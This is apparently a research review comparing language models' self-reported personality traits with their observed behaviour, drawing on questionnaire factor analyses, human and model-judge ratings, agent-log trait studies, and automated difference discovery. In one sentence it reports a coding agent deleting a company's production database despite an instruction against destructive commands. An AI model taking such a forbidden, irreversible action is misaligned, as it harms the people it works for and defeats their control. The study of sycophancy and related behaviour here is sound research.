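The factor analysis used only the direct statements. Contreras looked for factors in the first 15 runs and checked them in the other 15. Because the 15 runs of a model are not independent, each run counted as one fifteenth of a subject. After an oblique rotation, 100 of the 240 statements loaded at .40 or more on one factor and below .30 on all others.

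| Factor | Items | Alpha | Congruence between halves | Meaning of a high score, according to Contreras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 29 | .972 | .976 | adapts to the user, structures answers, engages |
| Deference | 26 | .974 | .973 | stays within the request, withholds its own judgment |
| Guardedness | 16 | .936 | .968 | refuses ambiguous requests, is cautious |
| Boldness | 10 | .930 | .957 | is original, confident and opinionated |
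| Verbosity | 19 | .940 | .961 | adds disclaimers, preambles and offers of more help |

None of the five closely matches a Big Five trait. The largest correlation was .53, between Boldness and extraversion, and no correlation remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

Contreras chose five factors partly by judgment. The registered plan was to use parallel analysis, which suggested 19 factors. That is close to the maximum of 24 dimensions on which 25 models can differ, and many of the 19 had no more than three items with high loadings. Contreras therefore compared solutions with five to nine factors, but none with fewer than five. The five-factor solution kept the most items, replicated best and was the easiest to interpret.

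The five-factor structure fit poorly in the confirmatory analysis. The comparative fit index measures how much better a proposed structure reproduces the data than a model in which all items are unrelated. The registered plan required a value above .90, but the strict five-factor structure reached .528, and a looser version that lets items load on several factors reached .646. The index tends to fall as the number of items per factor grows. With only the four best items per factor, it rose to .864 for the strict version and .943 for the looser one. The five factors together account for 31% of the variance in the 240 statements.

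Contreras relies instead on the congruence coefficients. Because both halves of the data come from the same 25 models, high congruence shows only that 15 runs are enough to average out random variation in the answers. A new set of models could still produce different factors. To check this, Contreras repeated the analysis 17 times, leaving out one developer each time. In every analysis, at least 90 of the 100 items stayed on their original factor, and in 13 of the 17, every factor had a congruence of .90 or more with the original. The lowest congruence was .611, for Verbosity when OpenAI's four models were left out.

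The scores of one small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Nano, probably explain much of this. It scored 1.81 on Verbosity, 3.72 standard deviations below the average. In standardized units, the squared deviations of the 25 models add up to 24. GPT-5.4 Nano contributes 3.72², or 13.8, which is more than half of the variation in self-reported Verbosity.

### Factors or habits of agreeing?

The scoring key suggests that all five factors may reflect a model's tendency to agree or disagree with statements regardless of their content. Every retained item within a factor counts in the same direction, so a model scores high on Guardedness, Boldness or Verbosity by agreeing with all the items, and on Responsiveness or Deference by disagreeing with all of them. Reverse-keyed statements should have prevented this, but those that were retained loaded in the same direction as the statements they should have balanced.

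Some items that seem to conflict affect a score in the same direction. The strongest item on Responsiveness is "I treat user instructions as a starting point rather than a fixed specification", and disagreeing with it raises the score. Disagreeing with a nearly opposite statement, about following instructions exactly even when another approach would work better, also raises the score. A model raises its Boldness score by agreeing that it states things plainly without qualification, and also by agreeing that it adds reminders that individual situations differ.

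A model that tends to reject statements of any kind would therefore look responsive, and one that tends to accept them would look bold. Meyer and colleagues measured this response bias on human inventories and found that a scale looked more reliable when it had fewer items on which the trait and the bias lead to opposite answers. The bias could account for part of the high alphas in Contreras's study. The Big Five questionnaire in that study showed the effect directly, as its extraversion scale had an alpha of .93 with only the forward items and .17 with the reverse items included.

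The correlations between the models' factor scores fit this account too. If models differ in how readily they agree, Responsiveness should correlate negatively with Boldness and positively with Deference, and Deference should correlate negatively with Guardedness. The observed correlations were −.63, .43 and −.64, the three largest in absolute value in the set.

Still, a single habit of agreeing would have produced one factor, so the content of the items must matter too. For example, six of the 16 Guardedness items come from the original set on refusal. Contreras acknowledges that a tendency to agree may inflate the alphas, but reports that forward and reverse items within a factor differ by at most 0.22 points on average. The five factors are best understood as a mix of content and response habits in unknown proportions.

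The name "Deference" doesn't describe that factor's items well. All 25 models scored low, between 1.01 and 1.98 on the five-point scale, because they agreed with mostly flattering statements, such as that they re-examine the evidence when a user objects or suggest a better way to reach the user's goal. The factor may measure how strongly a model endorses a favorable description of itself.

### Ratings of 2,500 chat responses

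To observe behavior, Contreras wrote 20 prompts in the style of ordinary users, four for each factor. In one, the user asks for the difference between a crocodile and an alligator, which a wordy model could answer at length. In another, the user plans to boil an expensive steak for 20 minutes and asks for thoughts, and a deferential model might not object. In a Guardedness prompt, the user asks for a realistic thriller scene in which the main character obtains a fake driver's license. Each model answered each prompt five times, giving 2,500 responses.

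People and model judges rated the responses on five statements, one per factor. The statement for Verbosity was that the AI gave more information than the user had asked for. The 151 human raters, recruited online, gave 906 ratings of 300 responses. Three model judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the full set of responses, except that none judged a model from its own developer.

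The table gives correlations across the 25 models. The last two columns concern the noise in the human ratings.

| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges | Reliability of human ratings | Self-report and people, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 | .47 | .26 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 | .31 | −.18 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 | .62 | −.18 |
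| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 | .50 | .14 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 | .31 | .71 |
| Mean | .09 | .13 | .51 | | |

People and judges agreed reasonably well about how the models behaved (mean correlation .51). The models' self-reports hardly agreed with either, and their mean correlation with human ratings was .09 (95% confidence interval −.07 to .18).

Self-ratings most clearly failed to match observers' ratings on guardedness, because observers agreed most about that trait. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself far less guarded than the average model (1.98 standard deviations below), but people rated it slightly above average (+0.27). Llama 4 Maverick rated itself a little below average (−0.32), but people rated it far above (+1.92).

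The human scores are limited, however, because each model's score rests on only 7 to 19 responses and the models were not all rated on the same prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 received no human ratings on the prompts for Responsiveness or Boldness. If one model's sample contains more of the delicate requests, people may rate it as more guarded than a model whose sample is mostly about topics such as crocodiles and litter boxes. Contreras removed this problem by comparing the models within each prompt, and only Verbosity then showed a reliable positive correlation across all 20 prompts, a modest .22 on average. The judges rated every response, but self-reports correlated little better with their ratings (.13).

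Counts of words and phrases, which need no rater, gave similar results. Self-reported Verbosity correlated at only .12 with the number of words in a model's answers, .26 with its disclaimers and .35 with its offers of further help. Human ratings of Verbosity correlated at .44 with the word count. A count of refusal phrases was not a useful check on Guardedness, because models that people rated as more guarded used fewer of these phrases (r = −.42). The list included phrases such as "consult a doctor", which can appear in a helpful answer.

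### Correcting for unreliable ratings

A low correlation can mean that two things are unrelated or that one of the measurements is noisy. If the noise is random, researchers can estimate what the correlation would be without it:

r_corrected = r / √(r_xx · r_yy)

Here r is the observed correlation, and r_xx and r_yy are the reliabilities of the two measures. The square root is the highest correlation one would expect, even if the true scores matched perfectly.

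Contreras estimated the reliability of the human ratings by splitting each model's ratings at random into two halves and correlating the halves across the 25 models, repeating this a thousand times. Half the ratings are noisier than the full set, so the Spearman–Brown formula was used to convert the correlation h between halves into a reliability of 2h/(1 + h). For Verbosity the reliability was .31, which corresponds to a correlation of only about .18 between halves. For the questionnaire's reliability, Contreras used its stability between runs, which was .994.

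The ceiling for Verbosity is then √(.994 × .31), or about .56. Dividing the observed correlation of .40 by that ceiling gives a corrected value of .71. For Guardedness the ceiling is .78, and the correction only changes the correlation from −.14 to −.18. Noisy ratings can therefore explain most of the shortfall for Verbosity but not the failure of the other four factors.

Correcting the correlation to .71 does not make the evidence any stronger. The confidence interval for the observed correlation runs from −.18 to .70. Dividing both ends by .56 gives a range from −.32 to 1.25, which includes impossible values above 1. GPT-5.4 Nano again has a large influence on the result. People also gave it the lowest Verbosity rating of all the models, 1.77 standard deviations below average. Each model adds the product of its two standardized scores, divided by 24, to the correlation. GPT-5.4 Nano adds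 about .27, well over half of the total. When Contreras left out one developer at a time, the correlation fell as low as .20.

The estimated reliabilities may also be too high. Two random halves of a model's ratings often include ratings of the same response, so they agree partly because of which responses people happened to see. If so, the true ceilings on the correlations are lower, and the near-zero correlations are somewhat weaker evidence than they seem.

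### Agreement between self-reports and model judges

On Responsiveness, self-reports correlated at .53 with the model judges' ratings but at only .18 with people's ratings. A researcher who used only model judges would have concluded that the Responsiveness scale works. Adding more model judges would not have exposed the problem, because a bias they all share does not reduce the agreement between them.

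Length and formatting might explain the correlation, if models that write long or heavily formatted text score higher both with judges and in self-reports. But when Contreras controlled for answer length, formatting and exclamation marks, the correlation with the judges rose to .67. Post-training may also teach models a common idea of what a good assistant sounds like, which would affect both how they describe themselves and how they rate others. A third possible cause is general capability. The three Claude models gave themselves the highest Responsiveness scores, and two small models, Gemma 3 27B and Phi 4, gave themselves the lowest. If more capable models reject more of the statements and also write answers that judges prefer, the two scores will correlate even if neither measures responsiveness.

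With 25 models, however, the difference between the correlations of .53 and .18 could be due to chance. Contreras tested this difference for one factor and got p = .042, but did not correct for the other four factors. The result would not be significant after that correction.

Contreras also tested whether a single underlying trait could explain all three sets of scores. If self-reports, judges' ratings and human ratings have non-negative loadings a, b and c on one trait, their correlations are ab between self-reports and judges, bc between judges and people, and ac between self-reports and people. The product of the first two, ab²c, cannot exceed ac because b² is at most 1. The correlation between self-reports and people should therefore be at least .53 × .59, or about .31. The observed correlation is lower, at .18, but the confidence interval for the shortfall includes zero. An earlier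 version of the analysis rejected the single-trait account, but it had added up items without reversing those with negative loadings. When Contreras corrected this error, the analysis no longer rejected the account.

A study would need about 50 models to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of .40, and more if several of the models share a developer.

### Why the answers might not match

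Contreras favors the simplest explanation, which is that self-description and behavior are largely separate in current models. Post-training shapes what a model writes when asked about itself, but nothing forces those answers to match what the model does in other conversations.

Experiments with personas support this view. If the same trait controlled a model's self-description and its behavior, a change in one should show up in the other. *The Personality Illusion* gave 18 models personality questionnaires and tasks from psychology. Post-training had made the models' self-descriptions more stable and consistent, but they rarely predicted behavior. Instructions to adopt a personality changed the self-descriptions much more than the behavior. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) also found that personas stabilized self-reports without making behavior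 match them.

A second explanation is that rating scales lead models to answer differently from how they describe themselves in other formats. The questionnaire's scenarios offer some evidence for this. They are also self-reports and cover the same 12 areas as the direct statements, yet the two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders (mean correlation −.07). The direct scores are therefore not a consistent self-description, possibly in part because of the response habits discussed earlier. This weakens the broader conclusion. The study shows that agreement with a list of statements is a poor guide to behavior, but a model might still predict its own behavior well if asked in another way.

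Kocielnik and colleagues tested 11 models on four tasks, including measures of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), honesty and implicit bias. They asked each model about its intentions toward the specific behavior rather than about broad traits, following the Theory of Planned Behavior, a psychological framework. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, stated intentions predicted behavior about as well as they do in people, at least for behavior under voluntary control. Big Five scores predicted almost nothing under the same conditions.

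When the researchers moved the questions and the task to separate conversations, most of the agreement between answers and behavior disappeared. It persisted best for implicit bias and partly for honesty, but collapsed for sycophancy. A model's earlier answers are part of its input, so a model that has just written that it will disagree with a user may do so to stay consistent with that answer. Agreement within a conversation is therefore weak evidence of a lasting trait. Contreras used separate conversations throughout and found low correlations, which fits this result.

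The test of behavior may also have been too narrow. Averaging over all 20 prompts can hide a trait that only some of them bring out. A question about crocodiles, for example, gives a cautious model no reason to show caution. On the four prompts written for Guardedness, the correlation between self-reports and human ratings was .35, compared with −.14 over all 20 prompts, and it was positive for each of the four. But on the four Responsiveness prompts it was −.42, and the mean over all five factors was .01. These figures are based on only a few ratings per model, and the human scores on the Responsiveness prompts had no measurable reliability.

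The wording of the rating statements may partly explain why only the Verbosity scale predicted ratings reasonably well. The Verbosity statement closely resembles one of the strongest items on that scale. For Responsiveness, people judged whether the answer fitted the user's specific situation. Most of that scale's 29 items instead concern following instructions, expressing confidence or adding unrequested material, so it is unlikely to predict those ratings well.

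### Self-reported archetypes and documented failures

Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, also conclude that models do not live up to their self-descriptions, but from a different kind of evidence. They asked 22 models to rate themselves on 464 pairs of opposites, such as "cruel" and "kind", on a scale from 0 (the left-hand word) to 100 (the right-hand word). The models were older than those in the other study and included GPT-4, GPT-5.2 and small open models from Meta and Alibaba.

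The pairs come from an online quiz in which people rated 2,000 fictional characters. Earlier work had reduced those ratings to six dimensions, including Fool to Hero, Angel to Demon, and Traditionalist to Adventurer. Prama's team placed the models on these dimensions without deriving new ones, so the study can show which characters a model resembles in its self-ratings, but not which dimensions distinguish models from each other. GPT-5 scored as a mixture of Angel and Hero, close to the android Data from *Star Trek*. Qwen2.5 32B, an open model, leaned toward Fool and Demon and rated itself as "traitorous" and "genocidal".

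Knowing whether a model's ratings are consistent with each other helps in interpreting the second result. To check this, the researchers predicted each of a model's 464 ratings from the other 463, using the correlations between traits among the fictional characters, and then correlated the predictions with the actual ratings. The resulting correlations ranged from .76 to .87 for the 12 models they class as closed, and from −.03 to .49 for the ten open models. Llama 4, for example, rated itself as kind and respectful but also as traitorous and incompetent.

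This may be the bias toward one end of the scale again. In the study's list of pairs, the favorable word is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, so a model that prefers high numbers will call itself both "kind" and "traitorous". Seven of the nine words that the researchers list as prominent in Llama 4's profile are on the right. When pairs are mixed this way, the bias lowers consistency, so it cannot explain the closed models' high values. Those models could have scored high by choosing the more flattering word in most pairs, since good traits tend to go together in fictional characters.

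The settings may also have contributed to the difference. Each model rated each pair only once. The paper gives a temperature of 1 for all models in one place and 0 for the closed models in another. If the closed models ran at 0, their answers contained less random variation.

To compare the models' self-ratings with their behavior, two annotators first matched descriptions of intended behavior in developers' published documents to the trait pairs. The most frequent traits were "knowledgeable", "competent" and "obedient". Nearly all models rated themselves as knowledgeable and competent, but they differed on obedience. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated itself toward the obedient end, while Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3 rated themselves further toward "rebellious". The researchers then compared these ratings with reported failures. Lawyers had filed court documents containing cases that ChatGPT invented. In April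 2026, a coding agent running on Claude deleted a company's production database in nine seconds, despite an instruction never to run destructive commands unless asked.

These cases show that models can fail at what they claim to do well, but they do not test the ratings. They come from court records, news reports and earlier research, and the researchers did not measure how often each of the 22 models fails. The cases therefore do not show whether Grok 4, which rated itself as more rebellious than Gemini 2.5 Pro, breaks more instructions. Even if every model overstated its obedience, the ratings could still rank the models correctly. Contreras tested the ranking and found that it was also wrong for most traits.

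Prama and colleagues plan to have people rate each model on all 464 pairs. Researchers could then compare self-reports directly with observer ratings on far more traits than the five tested so far. The pairs' mixed order also makes a bias toward high or low numbers easier to detect.

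## Traits inferred from records of agents at work

An agent is a language model that works toward a goal in steps. It runs a command, edits a file or opens a web page, reads the result, and then chooses its next step. The software that runs this loop, such as Claude Code or Codex, is called the harness. It supplies the instructions and tools and carries out the model's commands. The log of one run, from the task description to the last action, is called a trajectory. Trajectories record the model's behavior, and benchmark operators have published hundreds of thousands of them.

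*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) derives six trait dimensions from such logs. The researchers decided what to count, and the factors came from those counts, whereas Contreras had to decide which questions to ask models.

### From logs to 318 features

Zhao and colleagues collected 345,667 trajectories from 21 benchmarks. They removed very short logs, runs with several agents, and models that appeared in only one kind of task. They then drew at most 30 trajectories from each combination of model, task category and harness, which left 27,803 from 80 models and 50 harnesses. The 12 task categories include software engineering, web browsing, scientific research and dialogue with users. All the runs come from benchmarks, although the team calls them "real-world". Just over half of the sample (14,296 trajectories) comes from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of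 command-line tasks.

The researchers categorized what the agents did using a taxonomy from *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) built the taxonomy from 565 sentences in which researchers described their agents. Its ten main categories include planning (deciding what to do next), reasoning (working on information the agent already has), evaluating, executing and reflecting. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read all 947,383 steps in the sample, picked up to three short quotes from each step and assigned each quote to a category.

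The team used these labels to compute 211 functional features of four kinds. Some measure how frequent a behavior is, such as planning's share of all labels. Others measure how often two behaviors occur in the same step, how likely one is to follow another, or how a behavior is spread over the early, middle and late parts of a run.

Another 107 features describe the agent's language. The researchers removed code, file paths and terminal output from the agent's text and analyzed the rest with LIWC-22, a program that sorts words into categories such as articles, politeness and certainty. Most of these features are the percentage of words in one category. The text includes the agent's reasoning where the log contains it.

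### Removing the effects of task and harness

A model that ran mostly in a harness that demands plans will appear to like planning. To remove such effects, Zhao and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model to each feature:

yᵢ = μ + αₜ + βₕ + γₘ + eᵢ

Here yᵢ is the feature's value in trajectory i, μ is a constant, αₜ, βₕ and γₘ are the effects of the task category, the harness and the model, and eᵢ is everything else. The team subtracted the estimated task and harness effects from every value and added back the average of those effects. For example, a harness with an instruction to write a plan before each command might raise planning's share of the labels by .15 for every model. A model with a share of .40 in this harness and .25 in a neutral one would then get the same adjusted value in both.

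The researchers don't subtract γₘ, but the equation has to include it. Without it, the equation would attribute Claude's habits to any harness that ran mostly Claude models, and the subtraction would remove those habits. The researchers also dropped harnesses that had run only one model, since the data can't separate their effects from the model's.

The harness can change a model's behavior a great deal. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, analyzed 64,380 software-engineering runs and found large differences in every kind of action they measured when the same model ran in different harnesses. In Badertdinov and Golubev's *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026), for example, Claude Opus 4.7 made 37% of its edits with a built-in editing tool in a generic harness and 92% in Claude Code.

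The correction works only if a harness shifts every model by the same amount, which is not always true. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), adding a planning function to the harness lengthened the runs of the weakest model and shortened those of stronger ones. If a harness adds ten steps to one model's runs and removes ten from another's, its average effect is zero, so the correction changes nothing and the harness's effects remain in both models' scores.

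The equation also has no term for reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. Badertdinov and Golubev found that GPT-5.5 took 24.2 actions per task at medium effort and 43.4 at the highest setting. Claude Opus 4.8 checked its changes after the last edit in 13% of runs at low effort and 67% at the highest. The 318 features don't include the number of actions, but effort could also affect how often an agent plans or evaluates. If benchmark operators ran some models at higher effort than others, part of the resulting difference in behavior would look like a trait.

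### Three filters

Zhao and colleagues kept a feature only if it passed three tests. The first was stability within a task. They randomly split each model's trajectories for a task category into two halves, averaged the feature in each half, and correlated the two averages across all combinations of model and task. The correlation had to be at least .70 after the Spearman–Brown correction, which requires about .54 before it, since 2 × .54 / (1 + .54) = .70.

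The second test is consistency across tasks. If models that plan a lot in software engineering also plan a lot in web browsing, the two sets of averages correlate. The team calculated this correlation for every pair of task categories with at least four models in common, and required the correlations to average at least .30. They chose .30 because correlations between people's behavior in different situations rarely exceed it.

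The third test is whether the feature distinguishes models. The intraclass correlation is the share of the adjusted variance that lies between models rather than between trajectories of the same model:

ICC = σ²(between models) / (σ²(between models) + σ²(within models))

It had to reach .10. Of the 318 features, 179 passed the first test, 118 also passed the second, and 79 passed all three (31 functional and 48 linguistic). About three quarters of the features were therefore not trait-like. Of the 79 that passed, the most distinctive was the use of "we", with 49% of its variance between models.

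### Six factors

The researchers averaged each feature over a model's trajectories and ran two factor analyses with varimax rotation, one on functional features and one on linguistic features. Using parallel analysis, they kept two functional factors, planful and deliberate, and four linguistic factors. Scores are in standard deviations from the average model, and the last two columns show correlations across models.

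| Factor | Highest scores | Lowest scores | Task success | Release date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (1.98), Kimi K3 (1.72) | GPT-5.1 (−2.65), o4-mini (−1.75) | .38 | .42 |
| Deliberate | Kimi K2.7 Code (3.22), Llama 3.1 70B (3.13) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (−1.53), GPT-5 Nano (−1.51) | .06 | −.24 |
| Talkative | GPT-4o (3.17), Llama 3.1 405B (2.87) | GPT-5 Codex (−1.86), GPT-5.1 Codex (−1.50) | .00 | −.36 |
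| Responsible | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (4.33), GPT-4o (3.23) | Qwen3.6 27B (−1.54), Qwen3.7 Plus (−1.48) | −.31 | −.68 |
| Energetic | DeepSeek V3.2-Exp (1.92), MiniMax M2.1 (1.66) | GPT-5.6 Sol (−2.22), Kimi K3 (−1.97) | −.20 | −.53 |
| Absolutist | Gemini 3 Pro (4.18), DeepSeek V3.2 (3.49) | GPT-5.6 Sol (−1.85), MiniMax M2.1 (−1.50) | −.11 | −.06 |

A planful model writes out what it will do next at almost every step, and plans again after evaluating a result. GPT-5.1, at the low extreme, may plan once at the start and then run long batches of commands. A deliberate model analyzes what it has just observed before it acts, while a model that scores low on this trait makes one tool call after another with little comment.

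Some of the linguistic factors have names that go beyond what their features support. "Talkative", for example, measures the form of sentences rather than verbosity. Function words (.95) and articles (.87) load positively on it, and numbers (−.83) and long words (−.73) load negatively. A model that writes two complete sentences can therefore score higher than one that writes a page of terse notes.

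The "Responsible" trait has positive loadings for politeness (.83), "we" (.79) and "you" (.71), and negative loadings for "I" (−.62) and words of certainty (−.61). It has nothing to do with reliability or owning up to mistakes. Zhao and colleagues interpret the pattern as a style of writing that treats the reader as a coworker. But the word counts include the agents' reasoning, where "we" is common even when no one is being addressed ("we need to install a compiler").

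An "energetic" model uses the first person to describe what it is looking at and checking, with phrases like "let me check" and "Great, I can see". The "absolutist" trait is based on negations (.89) and all-or-none words such as "always" and "never" (.74). A model that reports many missing files would use "no" and "not" often without being dogmatic.

### Overlapping features and separate analyses

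The two functional factors explain 78% of the variance in their features, but the features overlap by construction. Twenty of the 31 features involve the labels for planning or reasoning. If a model plans in 60% of its steps, a planning step will follow a step of any kind about 60% of the time. The features "planning after evaluating", "planning after reflecting" and "planning after deciding" therefore all rise when a model plans more often, even if it has no particular habit of planning after any of these. The planful factor may largely be a count of planning labels. LIWC's categories overlap too, since "we" also counts as a personal pronoun, a pronoun and a function word.

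The team analyzed actions and words separately, so no factor could combine the two. Some of the six factors are correlated in the published scores, deliberate with talkative at about .60 and planful with responsible at about −.50. Six older models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek V2.5, Qwen2.5 72B and three Llama models) account for more than two thirds of the .60 correlation. Analyzing actions and words together might have merged some of the factors, perhaps into one that separates older conversational models from newer ones.

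### How well the annotator agreed with a person

To check GPT-OSS-120B's labels, one person labeled 56 steps from eight trajectories. Zhao and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was .30 overall, .22 for planning and .14 for reasoning, the two categories the functional factors depend on. GPT-OSS-120B found planning in 22 of the steps, while the person found it in 11.

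The taxonomy itself can be applied more reliably than that. When Gao and colleagues had three stronger models label 36 quotes, kappa with a human annotator ranged from .66 to .79, and two people reached .81 on a set of 90 quotes. But this task was easier because the quotes had already been selected. In the other study, the person and the model also had to notice the same behavior in a step.

The functional features passed the stability test, but their labels can still be wrong, because an annotator that makes the same mistake every time also gives stable results. Only random labeling errors largely cancel out over hundreds of steps. If GPT-OSS-120B labels every "Now I'll run the tests" as planning, the factor measures how often a model announces its next action, so a model that plans well but writes nothing between commands would score low.

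This could affect comparisons between developers. Of the 18 OpenAI models, 15 score below average on planful. OpenAI withholds the raw reasoning of many of its models, so their logs contain less text in which a plan could appear. The withheld reasoning can't fully explain the low scores, because GPT-4.1, which produces no hidden reasoning, also scores low (−1.10).

Badertdinov and Golubev avoided the problem by classifying actions with fixed rules. They analyzed 143,209 coding trajectories from 117 models and described each agent by eight features, such as its share of file reading and whether it ended without a passing test. They computed these profiles separately on two halves of the code repositories, then matched each profile to the most similar one in the other half. The two profiles belonged to the same agent in 85% of cases, compared with 0.9% expected by chance. The result was the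 same among the 107 agents that shared a generic harness, so differences between harnesses can't explain it, though differences in the mix of tasks may have contributed.

They also compared 60 pairs of agents that used the same harness and solved nearly the same share of tasks. All 60 pairs differed on at least two of six measures of working style, while comparisons of an agent with itself showed that much difference only 6% of the time. This is good evidence that models have stable ways of working, but it doesn't show that planful and deliberate are the right dimensions for describing them.

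### Stability of the factors

Zhao and colleagues repeated the whole analysis 12 times, leaving out one task category each time. The two functional factors appeared every time, with a congruence of at least .97. The talkative, responsible and energetic factors stayed at .86 or above. The absolutist factor was the least stable: its congruence fell to .61 without software engineering and .76 without science, and no matching factor appeared without dialogue. It also accounts for only 7% of the variance in the linguistic features.

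These repetitions are less demanding than they seem. Terminal-Bench supplies half the data, and its tasks are spread over six of the 12 categories, so leaving out one category never removes the whole benchmark. Every repetition also drew on the same pool of models from 11 developers, so the factors might change with a new sample of models.

Claude Opus 4.5 appears twice in the list of scores, under a dated and an undated name, apparently by mistake. If both entries are the same model, their scores should agree, which provides another check on the scores. On five factors they differ by .32 to .70 standard deviations, while two models picked at random would differ by about 1.1 on average. On the absolutist factor, one entry scores 2.38 and the other −.66.

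### Task success, release date and self-reports

Planful is the only factor with a clear positive correlation with task success (.38). Zhao and colleagues conclude that planning directly helps, but their data can't establish this. Newer models are more planful and generally more capable, so planfulness and success could rise together without one causing the other. The measure of success is also a raw average, which puts models that ran on harder benchmarks at a disadvantage.

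A behavior that goes with success in one agent may go with failure in another. Ma and colleagues calculated the relation between error rate and success separately for each combination of model and harness. Runs with fewer errors succeeded more often in 47 combinations and less often in 48. One agent may produce errors because it is lost, and another because it keeps testing its repairs.

The strongest trend over time is the fall in responsible scores (−.68). Among Claude Sonnet models, the score dropped from 4.33 for the June 2024 version of 3.5 to .84 for 3.7, −.18 for 4 and −1.30 for 4.6. Energetic scores also fell, from 1.50 for Sonnet 4 to −.79 for Sonnet 4.6. Zhao and colleagues suspect that post-training for agent work rewards terse execution over conversation, but they did not test this.

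Badertdinov and Golubev found that Claude Opus's average number of actions per task fell from 47.2 in version 4.6 to 33.2 in version 4.8, then rose to 47.6 in Opus 5. Among GPT models, it fell from 24.4 in GPT-5.4 to 12.8 in GPT-5.6 Sol. Changing the effort setting changed GPT-5.5's count by more than that.

Zhao and colleagues also compared the factors with self-reported Big Five scores. Across all pairs, the average absolute correlation was .11, and none was significant after correcting for the number of tests. The energetic factor correlated with extraversion at .07, and the planful factor with conscientiousness at .12. The responsible factor correlated with agreeableness at −.20, the opposite of what the researchers expected. In people, self-reported traits correlate with matching behavior at about .30.

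The result agrees with Contreras's finding that models' answers hardly predict their behavior, but it is weak evidence of a gap between the two. The researchers matched factors to traits by their meaning, and a tendency to say "let me check" corresponds only loosely to extraversion. Meyer and colleagues also showed that response bias accounts for most of the variation between models in Big Five scores, so the questionnaire may have measured little that could correlate with behavior. The reported p-values imply a sample of about 65 models, which gives the correlation of .07 a 95% confidence interval from −.18 to .31. That interval just includes the human value.

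### Four axes fixed in advance

Jeong (2026) also measured behavior in *MTI* but chose the dimensions beforehand, drawing on earlier experiments with models playing games and on published research. The Model Temperament Index has four axes: reactivity (how much answers change when the setting changes but the task doesn't), compliance, sociality (unprompted attention to the relationship with the user) and resilience (how well answers hold up under stress). Jeong rejected a fifth candidate, coherence, because larger models are more coherent and the index was meant to measure disposition rather than ability.

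The tests covered ten open models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. In one compliance test, the model gives an opinion, for instance on remote work, and the user then disagrees in five increasingly forceful messages. Gemma 2 reversed its position on every topic, while Qwen3 never did. In one resilience test, the question contains a false claim, such as that South Korea has moved its capital from Seoul to Sejong. Gemma 2 kept 93% of its normal quality on this test and Qwen3 kept 81%, the lowest of the ten, so a model can hold its opinions firmly and still accept false claims.

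Benchmark logs would rarely show this contrast, because few tasks include a user who keeps objecting. None of the six factors from agent logs concerns giving in to pressure. The main advantage of choosing axes in advance is that the researcher can create situations that bring out a trait.

The scoring is crude. For sociality, a program counts words such as "team", "morale" and "stress" in a model's answers to two requests, one neutral and one that mentions an exhausted team with low morale, and compares the results. A model can raise its score just by repeating words from the prompt. Part of the reactivity score comes from models' ratings of how similar their own answers are, although the index is supposed to avoid self-report.

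Jeong reports that the four axes are largely independent, with correlations of at most .41 in absolute value across nine instruction-tuned models. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of −.41 runs from −.84 to .35, so two of the axes could still be strongly related. Low correlations also wouldn't show that the four axes cover the main differences between models.

Two of the index's axes combine scores that don't rise together in its own data. Compliance combines yielding to the user's opinion with obeying format rules, such as writing exactly three sentences, and the two scores are uncorrelated (r = .002). Within resilience, coping with overload and resisting false premises are negatively correlated (r = −.48). A factor analysis of the separate tests across enough models could show whether each pair belongs on one dimension.

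## Automated discovery of differences between two models' answers

Jeong chose the axes of the Model Temperament Index in advance. A language model can instead propose axes by reading two models' answers to the same prompts and describing how they differ. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) describes a system that does this. Each axis, called a vibe, has a name and a description of both ends, such as "Tone: low = formal, high = friendly".

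### How VibeCheck works

The input is a set of prompts, each with answers from models A and B and a record of which answer a user preferred. The program then runs four steps, usually three times.

1. GPT-4o reads 20 randomly chosen prompts with their paired answers, five at a time, and lists axes on which the answers differ. Each batch yields five to ten axes, and GPT-4o merges those that mean roughly the same.
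2. Two cheaper judges, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B, compare the answers in each pair on each axis. The score is 1 if A's answer is higher, −1 if B's is higher, and 0 if they are equal or the axis does not apply. Each judge sees the pair twice, with the order swapped, and its score becomes 0 if the order changes its verdict. The program averages the two judges' scores and rounds .5 to 1 and −.5 to −1.
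3. The program drops axes on which the judges disagree too often or the models hardly differ.
4. A linear classifier uses the scores on the remaining axes to guess which model wrote which answer. A language model then reads the pairs that the classifier got wrong and looks for axes that are not yet on the list.

Dunlap and colleagues want a vibe to be well-defined, differentiating and user-aligned. An axis is well-defined if different judges order the answers in the same way. Cohen's kappa measures this:

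κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of pairs on which the judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The program drops axes with a kappa below .2.

An axis is differentiating if one model is consistently higher on it. The separability score is the average of the scores ν over all pairs in the data set D:

s = (1/|D|) Σ ν(p, o_A, o_B)

where p is a prompt and o_A and o_B are the two answers. The score is 1 if A is always higher and −1 if B always is. The program drops axes that score below .05 in either direction.

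An axis is user-aligned if it helps to predict which answer users prefer. The researchers fit a logistic regression on all k remaining axes:

P(user prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁ν₁ + … + βₖνₖ)))

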